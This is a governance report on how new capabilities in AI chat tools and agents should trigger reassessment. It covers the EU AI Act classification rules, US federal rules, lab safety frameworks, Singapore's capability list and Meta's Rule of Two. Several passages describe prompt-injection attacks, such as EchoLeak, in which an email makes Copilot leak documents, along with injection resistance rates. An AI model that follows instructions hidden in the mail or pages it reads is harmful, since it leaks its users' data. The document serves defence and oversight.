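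Each result applies only to the model tested. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna resisted indirect attacks slightly better than Sol, at 2.94 per cent. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic considered more capable overall than Opus 5, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test, at 2.8 per cent. When a provider replaces the model behind a chat window, it may raise or lower this risk without changing any feature. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. In Anthropic's tests of agents, however, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

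In 2025 Willison was sceptical of products that claimed to catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he called a failing grade in web security. The best results of 2026 are above 95 per cent, but his reasoning still holds because an attacker needs to find only one attack that gets through.

### How users grant more autonomy over time

An agent's autonomy depends on its users as well as its features. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with its API, which other companies use to build on Claude. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to approving everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent.

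Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work between the user's request and the point where it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was less impressed, and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the numbers. Stepping in later works well for a bad edit to a file, which the user can undo, but not for an email that has already been sent.

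Part of the rise may be because people who reach 750 sessions were more trusting from the start, since those who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it. Anthropic's explanation, that trust builds up gradually, is also plausible.

The longest turns also grew. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models don't fully explain it, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session, so relying on the agent more was often sensible.

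Anthropic's wider figures are mostly reassuring. In a sample of nearly a million actions through the API, 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, is ordinary office work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, so the irreversible share could be higher for a tool that handles correspondence. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

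The vendor can also change the default setting. Willison noted that later in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Claude Code decides whether an action may go ahead. He thinks this is better than constant requests for approval, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. In 11 per cent of the cases he discussed, however, auto mode would not have prevented the action. An approval record that relies on "a person confirms each action" may therefore not match practice, because users have turned the setting off, the vendor has replaced it, or people confirm actions without reading them.

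### Whether agents only expose existing access problems

Some vendors argue that agents add little risk of their own. Microsoft's *Building trustworthy AI* says that agents generally act as the user who calls them and gain no new permissions, so they expose an organisation's existing access problems "faster". If staff can open too many files, the remedy is to correct the permissions, which the organisation should have done anyway.

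An assistant that respects the events officer's permissions can't summarise personnel files the officer has no access to. Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker can take, whatever the model does.

But speed matters more than Microsoft's wording suggests. Information such as a colleague's pay, in the Australian operators' example, can stay private because it takes effort to find, and an assistant that searches in seconds removes that protection. The organisation was safer before the assistant arrived, though Microsoft could reply that the effort of searching was never a real safeguard. Correcting the organisation's permissions may take months.

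Using one agent across an organisation also adds risk, because a single fault can cause the same error in every department before the first audit. Microsoft compares agents with people who approve expense claims, whose mistakes organisations manage through audits and limits on the damage. That comparison works when errors are occasional and unrelated, as when a careless manager approves a few bad claims.

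Hidden instructions are the hardest case for Microsoft's argument. A permission check identifies the account requesting a file, but not the source of the instructions the tool is following. TechRepublic explained that EchoLeak got around the strict permission models Copilot was built to follow. The attacker had no access to the victim's documents, but Copilot did, and it could act on the attacker's email. Correcting every excessive permission would have put fewer documents at risk, but those the victim needed for work would still have been exposed. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider misuses authority that the program legitimately holds.

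Microsoft's argument also depends on the word "generally", because some agents run under their own identity. Microsoft itself lists the agent's identity among the things an organisation should settle. *With Great Capabilities* warns that a badly built tool may fail to check the user's permissions before carrying out a privileged action. A tool with memory can also retain information that its user is no longer allowed to see. If the events officer moves to another department and loses access to the complaints mailbox, the tool may still remember what it read there.

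## How classification by use works, and what it misses

An organisation that rates a chat tool by what staff do with it uses much the same method as the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the law as a set of rules about "specific uses of AI". European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the law regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities instead. A chat tool counts as a system, not a model, so its risk tier depends on how it is used.

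Suppose the events officer's council is in an EU country and its approved chat tool has just gained a connector that reads and sends email.

### From intended purpose to a tier

Classification starts from the intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for this is the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation, so at this stage it doesn't matter what the events officer actually does with the tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also have providers describe the system's functions to make its scope clear.

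The provider then compares that purpose with two annexes. Annex I lists EU laws on the safety of products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Its entries are fairly specific, and those under employment, for example, cover systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Neither annex lists drafting or summarising.

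Article 6(3) makes an exception for a system that has an Annex III use but poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. A tool that puts job applications into a common format could qualify, unless it profiles the applicants. The provider itself judges whether its system qualifies. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the provider must still document its reasons before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see them.

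The Act places each system in one of four tiers. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems need risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and the rest are subject to almost no requirements. The council's chat tool would probably be subject to transparency duties at most.

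The tool stays in the same tier when the mail connector is added, although an outsider can now send it instructions by email. The provider still describes an assistant for drafting, summarising and similar office work, and Annex III has no entry for reading mail, running code, remembering conversations or acting without confirmation. Article 6(3) depends on how much the system influences a decision, which the connector hasn't changed. A new capability affects the classification only indirectly, if the provider begins to describe a new purpose for the tool.

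The 2026 amendment made capability a factor in one narrow case. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can cover a system built for a different purpose if its "capabilities or user-facing functionalities", among other factors, make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A chat tool that gained image generation without adequate safeguards could therefore become illegal on the day of the update. EU lawmakers haven't written a similar capability-based rule for office assistants that read mail.

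### Two ways a change can count

Under the Act, a modified system may need a new assessment, or may enter the high-risk tier for the first time, by one of two routes.

| | Substantial modification | Changed purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Articles 3(23) and 25(1)(b) | Article 25(1)(c) |
| Applies to | Systems that are already high-risk | Systems not classified as high-risk, including general-purpose ones |
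| What has to change | Compliance with the high-risk requirements, or the assessed purpose, in a way the first assessment did not foresee | The intended purpose, so that the system becomes high-risk |
| Consequence | New conformity assessment | High-risk duties apply for the first time |

In both cases, an outside party that makes the change takes on the provider's duties.

A new capability can amount to a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of functions that let a high-risk system use external tools and work more autonomously. Schnurr also describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer's HR department reconfigures it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds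 it performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings, those changes together are probably a substantial modification.

Smaller changes are harder to judge. HR might lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's own settings, or the vendor might swap the underlying model for a newer one. Whether either change counts depends largely on the first assessment, because changes the provider planned for there do not count. Schnurr points out that a provider can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the original scope.

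Unlike the retailer's system, the council's chat tool never had a first assessment under the Act, because it was never high-risk. The provider can add browsing, code execution, memory and agents, and Article 3(23) will not apply to any of them.

An organisation that uses a low-risk tool can become the provider of a high-risk system only by changing the tool's purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant and uses it to build a recruiting tool that ranks CVs into a shortlist. The assistant is technically unchanged, but the company has given it a purpose listed in Annex III and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the council's HR department did this, the council would have to carry out the conformity assessment and write the documentation, or stop. Merely letting the mail connector switch on does not change the tool's purpose.

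Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that some organisations that deploy Annex III systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before deployment, and update that assessment if relevant elements change during use. An approval record with a similar clause would improve on most of those described earlier. But the duty begins in December 2027 and covers only high-risk systems.

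### Assistants without an assessed baseline

Schnurr argues that both routes suit systems built for one job and fit general-purpose assistants badly. Substantial modification compares the changed system with the one the provider assessed. A general-purpose assistant usually has no such assessment, so the comparison has no agreed starting point. Changed purpose is similarly hard to apply, because a tool that people can use for almost anything has no narrow purpose to depart from.

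Ordinary office use can be hard to classify. Schnurr imagines a company that licenses an assistant for all its employees, including HR. HR staff still rank candidates by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare skills and experience systematically. It is unclear whether this gives the assistant a high-risk purpose, because nobody decided to deploy it for recruitment, but its comparisons may affect who gets an interview. The same question arises when university lecturers use an assistant to write model answers and then mark students' work against them by hand.

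If regulators set a low threshold here, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems and take on duties written for software companies. Schnurr thinks this could defeat the Act's aim of matching the burden to the risk. If the threshold is high, applicants would lose protections that they would have had if the employer had bought recruitment software to do the same work.

Classification by use fits agents even less well than chat tools. Suppose the provider adds planning and external tools, and the employer connects the assistant to its internal systems. If someone asks the assistant to clear a backlog in the recruitment inbox, it might sort the applications by apparent suitability as a step in that task. Software built to do this would be high-risk. Article 25(1)(c) applies when somebody modifies a system's purpose, but here nobody chose the new purpose. Schnurr concludes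 that the provision is "not well-suited" to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour, and he asks for guidance on how the provider and the organisation should share responsibility.

Connected systems can also behave differently together even when none of them has changed much. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk, and its vendor recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The anaesthesia and ward-monitoring systems use that risk score as an input, and they now receive scores unlike those their vendors tested them on. The update alone is probably not a substantial modification, and nobody has changed the other systems. Similarly, a change in a connected system can alter what a chat tool reads or does.

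Schnurr's paper had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that the views are the author's alone, but Microsoft sells one of the assistants in question, and companies like it would benefit from the paper's advice that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules. This is a reason for caution about where Schnurr would draw the line. The argument about the missing baseline is safer, since anyone can check it against Article 3(23). He also suggests that regulators could periodically examine whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, which vendors may not welcome. As he frames it, this check would apply to high-risk systems, which leaves out ordinary office assistants.

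### What the Commission's draft would change

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are stricter about general-purpose assistants. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, those uses in effect become part of its intended purpose, and the system counts as high-risk. The Commission would apply this particularly where the system's functions and capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

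A tool's capabilities thus count as evidence of its intended purpose. The draft still distinguishes that purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside it. A provider can call CV ranking misuse if it consistently excludes recruitment, but not if it advertises help with any task at work, because it hasn't told customers to avoid that use.

This closes part of the gap by holding providers responsible for how broadly they market their tools. It also covers an office assistant that no employer formally deployed for hiring. If a provider launched a connector for recruitment software with a demonstration of shortlisting, the demonstration would count against the provider, however carefully it had worded its terms.

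But a new capability would seldom change a tool's classification under paragraph 12. Even a text-only tool can compare pasted CVs, so if its provider markets it for everything, it would probably already be high-risk on the day the council approves it, and adding an agent would not move it to a higher tier. A provider that consistently excludes the Annex III uses would keep its tool out of the high-risk tier even after adding the same agent. A new capability would matter mainly between these two cases, when a high-risk use was hardly feasible before. An assistant that gains access to the applicant database and can send rejections might be an example.

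Providers also have a strong reason to write consistent exclusions, because these let them avoid the high-risk duties. Under Article 25(2), as amended, a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk also need not help a customer who makes it high-risk. The customer would then have to meet the provider's duties without the original provider's technical documentation. A well-drafted exclusion therefore gives an organisation with an approval record as much reason to be concerned about how its own staff use the tool as to be reassured about the tool itself.

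Prompt injection also mostly falls outside the draft, because answering mail is not an Annex III use. A provider could comply fully with paragraph 12 while its tool remained in the low tier and open to such attacks.

The guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy (2026), a privacy software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Uuk's 24 November newsletter on the fortnight's developments mentions no adoption. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy nevertheless expects national authorities to treat them as a starting point. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could answer Schnurr's question about agents.

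Under paragraph 12, the provider would still make the first judgement. If the provider also built the assistant's underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, the amendment generally makes the Commission's AI Office the supervisor. National authorities still supervise most organisations that use such tools, so the council and its provider could have different supervisors for the same feature.

### When the rules take effect

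None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. EU lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act and were still working on the rest.

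For systems already on the market when the duties begin, the Act will apply only if their design later changes significantly (Article 111(2)). (The Commission's draft gives an older cut-off of August 2026, which the amendment has replaced.) Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design has not changed.

This is the one place where a new capability could bring a system under the rules. Suppose a vendor starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 and adds an agent in February 2028. If the agent is a significant change to the design, the vendor must meet the full requirements from then on. If the software never changes significantly, private employers could use it for years outside the high-risk rules. Under the original Act's recitals, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial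 modification, so the same uncertainties about settings and model swaps apply. The rule also gives vendors a reason to describe new features as minor.

The lawmakers seem to have had physical products in mind. According to the amendment's recitals, the grace period depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" reached the market, and it covers later units as long as the design stays the same. A cloud-based assistant has no units, and its provider may change it several times a month, so its grace period would probably be short if regulators did class it as high-risk under paragraph 12.

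### The US federal test for high-impact AI

The US government classifies its own agencies' use of AI by the decisions that the AI affects. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing, credit or government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, though an agency can document why a particular one is not. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, keep monitoring the AI, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

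The agency makes this classification and can base it on what its staff actually do, regardless of how the provider markets the tool. In Schnurr's HR example, the agency would have to judge whether the assistant's comparisons were a principal basis for choosing whom to interview. That may still be hard, because a manager who reads only the assistant's summary of each CV may sincerely believe that they made the decision themselves. But the question concerns the right facts, and the people who know those facts can answer it.

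The US test also responds somewhat better to autonomy. The output is one influence among several when a person reads the summary and decides, but it is the only basis for the action when an agent approves or refuses an application by itself. The new capability then makes the use high-impact if the effect is significant.

However, an agent that searches a mailbox and drafts replies would usually remain below the threshold, as would one that sends a resident a mistaken reply about a street market. The memorandum requires monitoring only for uses that an agency has already classified as high-impact. An agency that classified its chat tool as ordinary when approving it has no duty under those rules to watch for an update that might change its classification.

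### Medical scribes that began to suggest diagnoses

Rules based on use have caught a new feature in at least one field. AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinician's notes. Software that only turns speech into text is generally not a medical device, but some suppliers offered scribes that also suggest a diagnosis or treatment.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, reported in a July 2025 review that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond the purpose their suppliers had stated. Such a product may meet the legal definition of a medical device, which needs approval before sale, so suppliers might be breaking the law. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on scribes takes a similar approach, applying the medical device rules that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. A product that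 only transcribes would probably not count as a device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably would.

The rules worked because the feature was itself a regulated use. Medical device law covers software intended for diagnosis, so it applies when a supplier adds diagnostic suggestions. No comparable category covers reading mail or running code, which people do for every kind of purpose. The Australian regulator also checked more than the suppliers' own descriptions, which would have missed products whose functions had expanded beyond their stated purpose.

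The case is less encouraging about timing. A scribe's legal status could change as soon as the new feature arrived, but the regulator found such features already common in products clinics were using. A clinic that had approved a transcription tool would have had to notice the suggestions itself and know that they could change the tool's legal status.

### Why the setting matters

The scribes also show why regulators classify by use. The council's chat tool was low risk because its function was summarising. If it leaves a sentence out of the planning minutes, someone may have to correct the record. If a similar tool omits a qualification from a CV, an applicant may lose an interview, and if it omits an allergy from a consultation note, a patient may come to serious harm. The capability is the same in all three cases, so a rule based only on capability would be too strict for the minutes or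 too weak for the consultation note.

Classifying by use also reveals function creep, such as the events officer's move from using the tool for minutes to using it for job applications, which a list of features would not show. The applicants have the most at stake, and they have no reason to care whether the tool can also browse the web.

Another advantage of classifying by use is stability. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add new uses to it, but the list changes slowly enough for providers and employers to plan around it. Assistants change far faster, and Schnurr warns that if too many updates triggered new obligations, providers might hold back improvements to avoid the work, including some that make systems safer.

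These arguments are strongest for harm that a decision does to the person it concerns. EchoLeak was a different kind of problem, because an employer could have listed every use of Copilot correctly and still been exposed to it. The danger would have been much the same whether an employee was summarising minutes or reviewing applications.

A use-based rule could try to cover this by describing uses more precisely. Most reviewers would rate "summarising documents that the officer pastes in" differently from "summarising a mailbox that anyone can write to, with permission to send replies". But the second description includes the tool's capabilities and permissions, so the organisation would have to rewrite it whenever either changed.

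## How capability-based triggers work, and what they miss

A capability-based trigger is a rule that requires a new assessment or new controls when a system becomes able to do a specified thing. The council's mail connector could trigger such a rule even though the officer's use of the tool hasn't changed. Whoever writes the rule has to decide what to measure, what level triggers it and what must happen next. Existing rules apply these triggers to the AI model, the whole tool, or the permissions the tool holds.

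### Training compute and the AI Act

The AI Act classifies the council's chat tool by use and the model inside it by capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if benchmarks and other technical methods show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Capabilities are hard to judge directly, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. According to the European Commission, the provider of such a model must assess and manage its systemic risks, including those from autonomous capabilities and use in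 agents. The council has no duties under these rules.

Connecting a finished model to a browser or a mailbox involves no training, so the count stays the same. The Commission's power to designate individual models is meant to fill gaps like this, as the European Commission's *Recital 111* explains. Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider:

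- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and its number of registered end users

The European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Under *Article 52*, a provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation, and must give new reasons. The Commission can also update the compute threshold and the criteria.

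So the Act can take tools into account, but this helps an organisation with an approved chat tool very little. The Commission decides model by model, and describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. The leading chat tools also probably run on models already in the systemic-risk category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, names the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU. Once a model is in the category, adding a connector to the chat tool will not trigger the classification again.

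A new connector could still lead OpenAI to revise its risk report on the model. OpenAI has committed to doing so if it has reason to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because integrations into its own systems have materially increased them. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. But the risks in question are on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, far more harm than a leaked complaints mailbox would cause.

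### The laboratories' own thresholds

AI developers also set their own thresholds in published safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice (someone with only basic technical training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one when connected to suitable equipment.

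OpenAI runs automated tests on each model and may add deeper studies by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical needs them during development, and under the 2025 text OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified those safeguards.

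The framework also applies to an existing model again if OpenAI significantly changes how people can use it, such as by adding "significant new features", and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Most approval records lack this kind of capability trigger. However, OpenAI decides what counts as significant.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold, because "with the right tools and access" it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI therefore already assumes that the model has tools when it applies the threshold.

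### ChatGPT agent and the biology threshold

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined the web research of an earlier feature with a browser it could operate, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product classed as High for biological risk.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several minor improvements could together take a model over it.

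Some of the evidence suggests that the new tools made ChatGPT agent more capable. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 model on tasks that didn't benefit much from searching and combining sources, and better on tasks that did. On ten difficult questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Ten questions is a small sample, and the agent also used a new model, so extra training may explain some of the gain. In cybersecurity, the agent performed much like earlier models and stayed below High.

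The designation brought several safeguards, none of which required customers to do anything. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. One program checked all of the agent's traffic for biology content, and a second, more thorough one determined whether the user could see a flagged answer. Staff and automated systems also looked for accounts to ban.

An administrator at the council would have had about three weeks to read the system card before the agent reached Enterprise customers. The most useful parts for an employer concern data security rather than biology. OpenAI had turned off the agent's memory at launch, so that hidden instructions could not extract what ChatGPT remembered, and had restricted the terminal's network access. It said it might revisit both decisions. In one test of attacks designed to make the agent fetch and leak sensitive data, the model resisted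 67 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent. These figures cover the model alone, without the monitors and confirmation requests around it.

No threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to that result, because the framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI did add defences against prompt injection, but not because of the biology threshold. An employer that treated the High label as a general warning about the agent would have been right, partly by luck, to look more closely.

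The label soon became common. OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking, which it released the following month, as High in biology and chemistry. In August 2026, it rated the updated models it was introducing for ChatGPT conversations High in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A tool whose model is already rated High can gain a connector, a memory and an agent without any change to that rating.

Outsiders also find it hard to predict when these rules will apply. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. The scores rate written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and the researchers accept that low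 marks may be natural for such a young field. More relevant here is their criticism that companies often say they "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate". Because of this wording, a customer can't tell in advance whether a given feature would lead to a new assessment.

### Singapore's list of capabilities

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* describes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which Singapore's government technology agency developed with a university researcher. The framework applies to the whole tool. It divides 13 capabilities into three groups and attaches risks to each.

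| Group | Capabilities | One of the listed risks |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning, delegating to other agents, choosing tools | A plan that overlooks safety |
| Interaction | Conversation, images and audio, official communication, business transactions, internet search, computer use, other software interfaces | Hostile instructions on a website |
| Operational | Running code, managing files and data, managing systems | Deleting or overwriting files without instruction |

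The team responsible for a system declares the system's capabilities and looks up the risks of those capabilities and of the system's components and design. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood in its own setting. Risks that reach the organisation's chosen threshold need controls. The team must adopt Level 0 controls, should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, and is advised to add Level 2 controls for high-risk systems. The suggested controls against hostile websites are scanning for injected instructions with a filter, cleaning web content before it reaches the model, and using a structured search service instead of copying whole pages.

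The researchers work through two hypothetical systems. A research assistant with three capabilities has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the threshold and require 17 controls. A coding agent with seven capabilities has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass. The gap is partly due to different settings, because in the worked calculations a risk needs a likelihood of 4 to count for the research assistant but only 3 for the coding agent. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework empirically.

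The framework is mainly for teams that build agents. An organisation that buys a chat tool could use it as a trigger by listing the tool's capabilities in the approval record and reassessing the tool whenever the list grows. If the vendor added web search, the council would look up two new risks, hostile websites and unreliable information. But it couldn't apply all of the controls. Only the vendor can clean web pages before the model reads them, so the council might have to restrict search, turn it off or accept the risk.

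Under the framework, the team also assesses capabilities mostly one at a time. It judges risks from combinations as part of the residual risk, after applying the controls. Data theft usually depends on a combination of capabilities, so the team could work through the list correctly and leave the most serious problem until last.

### The Rule of Two

Meta published its *Agents Rule of Two* in October 2025 to deal with such combinations. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

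- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session without the text it has already read, the agent should not operate autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader. "Change state" includes deleting a file or altering a record, so the rule also covers damage that doesn't involve sending data out.

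An administrator can apply the Rule of Two by answering three yes-or-no questions about the tool as configured, without measuring the model. The order in which features were added doesn't matter. A tool that reads a mailbox already has properties A and B. Letting it send mail adds C, and web search can add C too, because its queries can send data out. The council would then have to turn something off or have a person approve the tool's actions.

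The rule is less reliable in some cases. An agent with only A and C may have no secrets to leak, but a hostile page could make it publish nonsense in the council's name. Memory can carry a hostile instruction into a session that is supposed to start fresh. The rule also relies on human approval in cases where people may be clicking "OK" without reading.

### Re-consent for browser extensions

Web browsers use a simpler trigger. Extensions, which are small programs that add features to a browser, have to request permissions, such as reading the pages a person visits. If an update to a Chrome extension requests a permission that would produce a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. The browser compares the old and new permissions, regardless of why the developer wants more access or whether the user's habits have changed.

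The same comparison would work for connectors:

*new permissions = permissions requested − permissions already accepted*

Suppose the council has accepted a connector that reads the events officer's mailbox. An update also asks to read shared mailboxes and send mail, so it triggers a review. The vendor could disable the whole connector, as Chrome does with extensions, but staff would lose a tool they rely on and press the administrator to accept quickly. It would be better to let the connector keep working with its old permissions until someone decides about the new ones.

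Part of this already exists, since Microsoft administrators had to approve requests for wider access from OpenAI's connectors. But custom actions can stay on after a developer modifies them. A useful comparison would therefore include what each action reads, changes and sends, and treat a modified action as new.

It also matters who accepts new permissions. Chrome normally asks the user, but when an organisation's administrator forces an extension onto staff computers, Chrome grants its permissions automatically, including any that later versions request. A company that manages extensions this way could therefore remove the check. For connectors, the request should go to whoever keeps the approval record, since an employee in the middle of a task has a strong incentive to click "Accept".

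Permissions cover only part of what a chat tool can do. A tool may be able to run code on the vendor's servers or remember a conversation without any access to the mail system. The same permission can also support very different features. An assistant that summarises the inbox when the officer asks may need the same access as one that watches it all day and decides what to work on.

### Problems of measurement

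A fair criticism of capability-based rules is that nobody knows everything a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound, because better tools or prompting may later reveal more. Tools also distort the tests, since a model that can browse may find the answer online, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability to reason. During SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, the agent apparently changed and began answering after a single short step instead of a long chain of searches. Its scores on those tests fell below o3's. Organisations constantly face this problem on a larger scale, because the tools they have approved can change after review.

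When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it assumes that the model has. That is sensible for biological weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic, but an employer that did the same for every possible harm would never approve anything. It is much easier to establish what a tool can do than what a model can do, though, and the council doesn't need a benchmark to find out whether its chat tool can send mail.

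Any fixed list of capabilities will miss something, as Singapore's does with memory. An organisation can reduce this problem by instead requiring a decision on any feature missing from the approval record, but it would then have many more decisions to make, most of them trivial.

A more basic weakness of compute thresholds is that they miss some sources of capability gains. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that recent gains have also come from training after the main run and from letting models use more computation on each answer, and concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. The thresholds also don't count gains from added tools. They are still useful as an easy first filter, since a developer can estimate training compute before anyone has tested the model, and the EU does not rely on them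 alone.

Xavier proposes that public institutions monitor changes in an AI system's tool use and autonomy themselves, and set rules in advance for when those changes trigger stricter access, independent review or suspension. His framework is untested, and a small council is unlikely to have the staff for it unless several councils share the work.

### Harmless uses

A trigger that ignores context will often flag low-risk uses. A trigger for browsing would apply equally to an events officer comparing the opening hours of street markets, which poses little risk, and to a colleague researching a confidential complaint. OpenAI's biology monitors also raised false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35 per cent of what the second monitor flagged was not in the dangerous categories, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. If staff see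 too many pointless reviews, they will probably stop reporting features or go back to unapproved tools.

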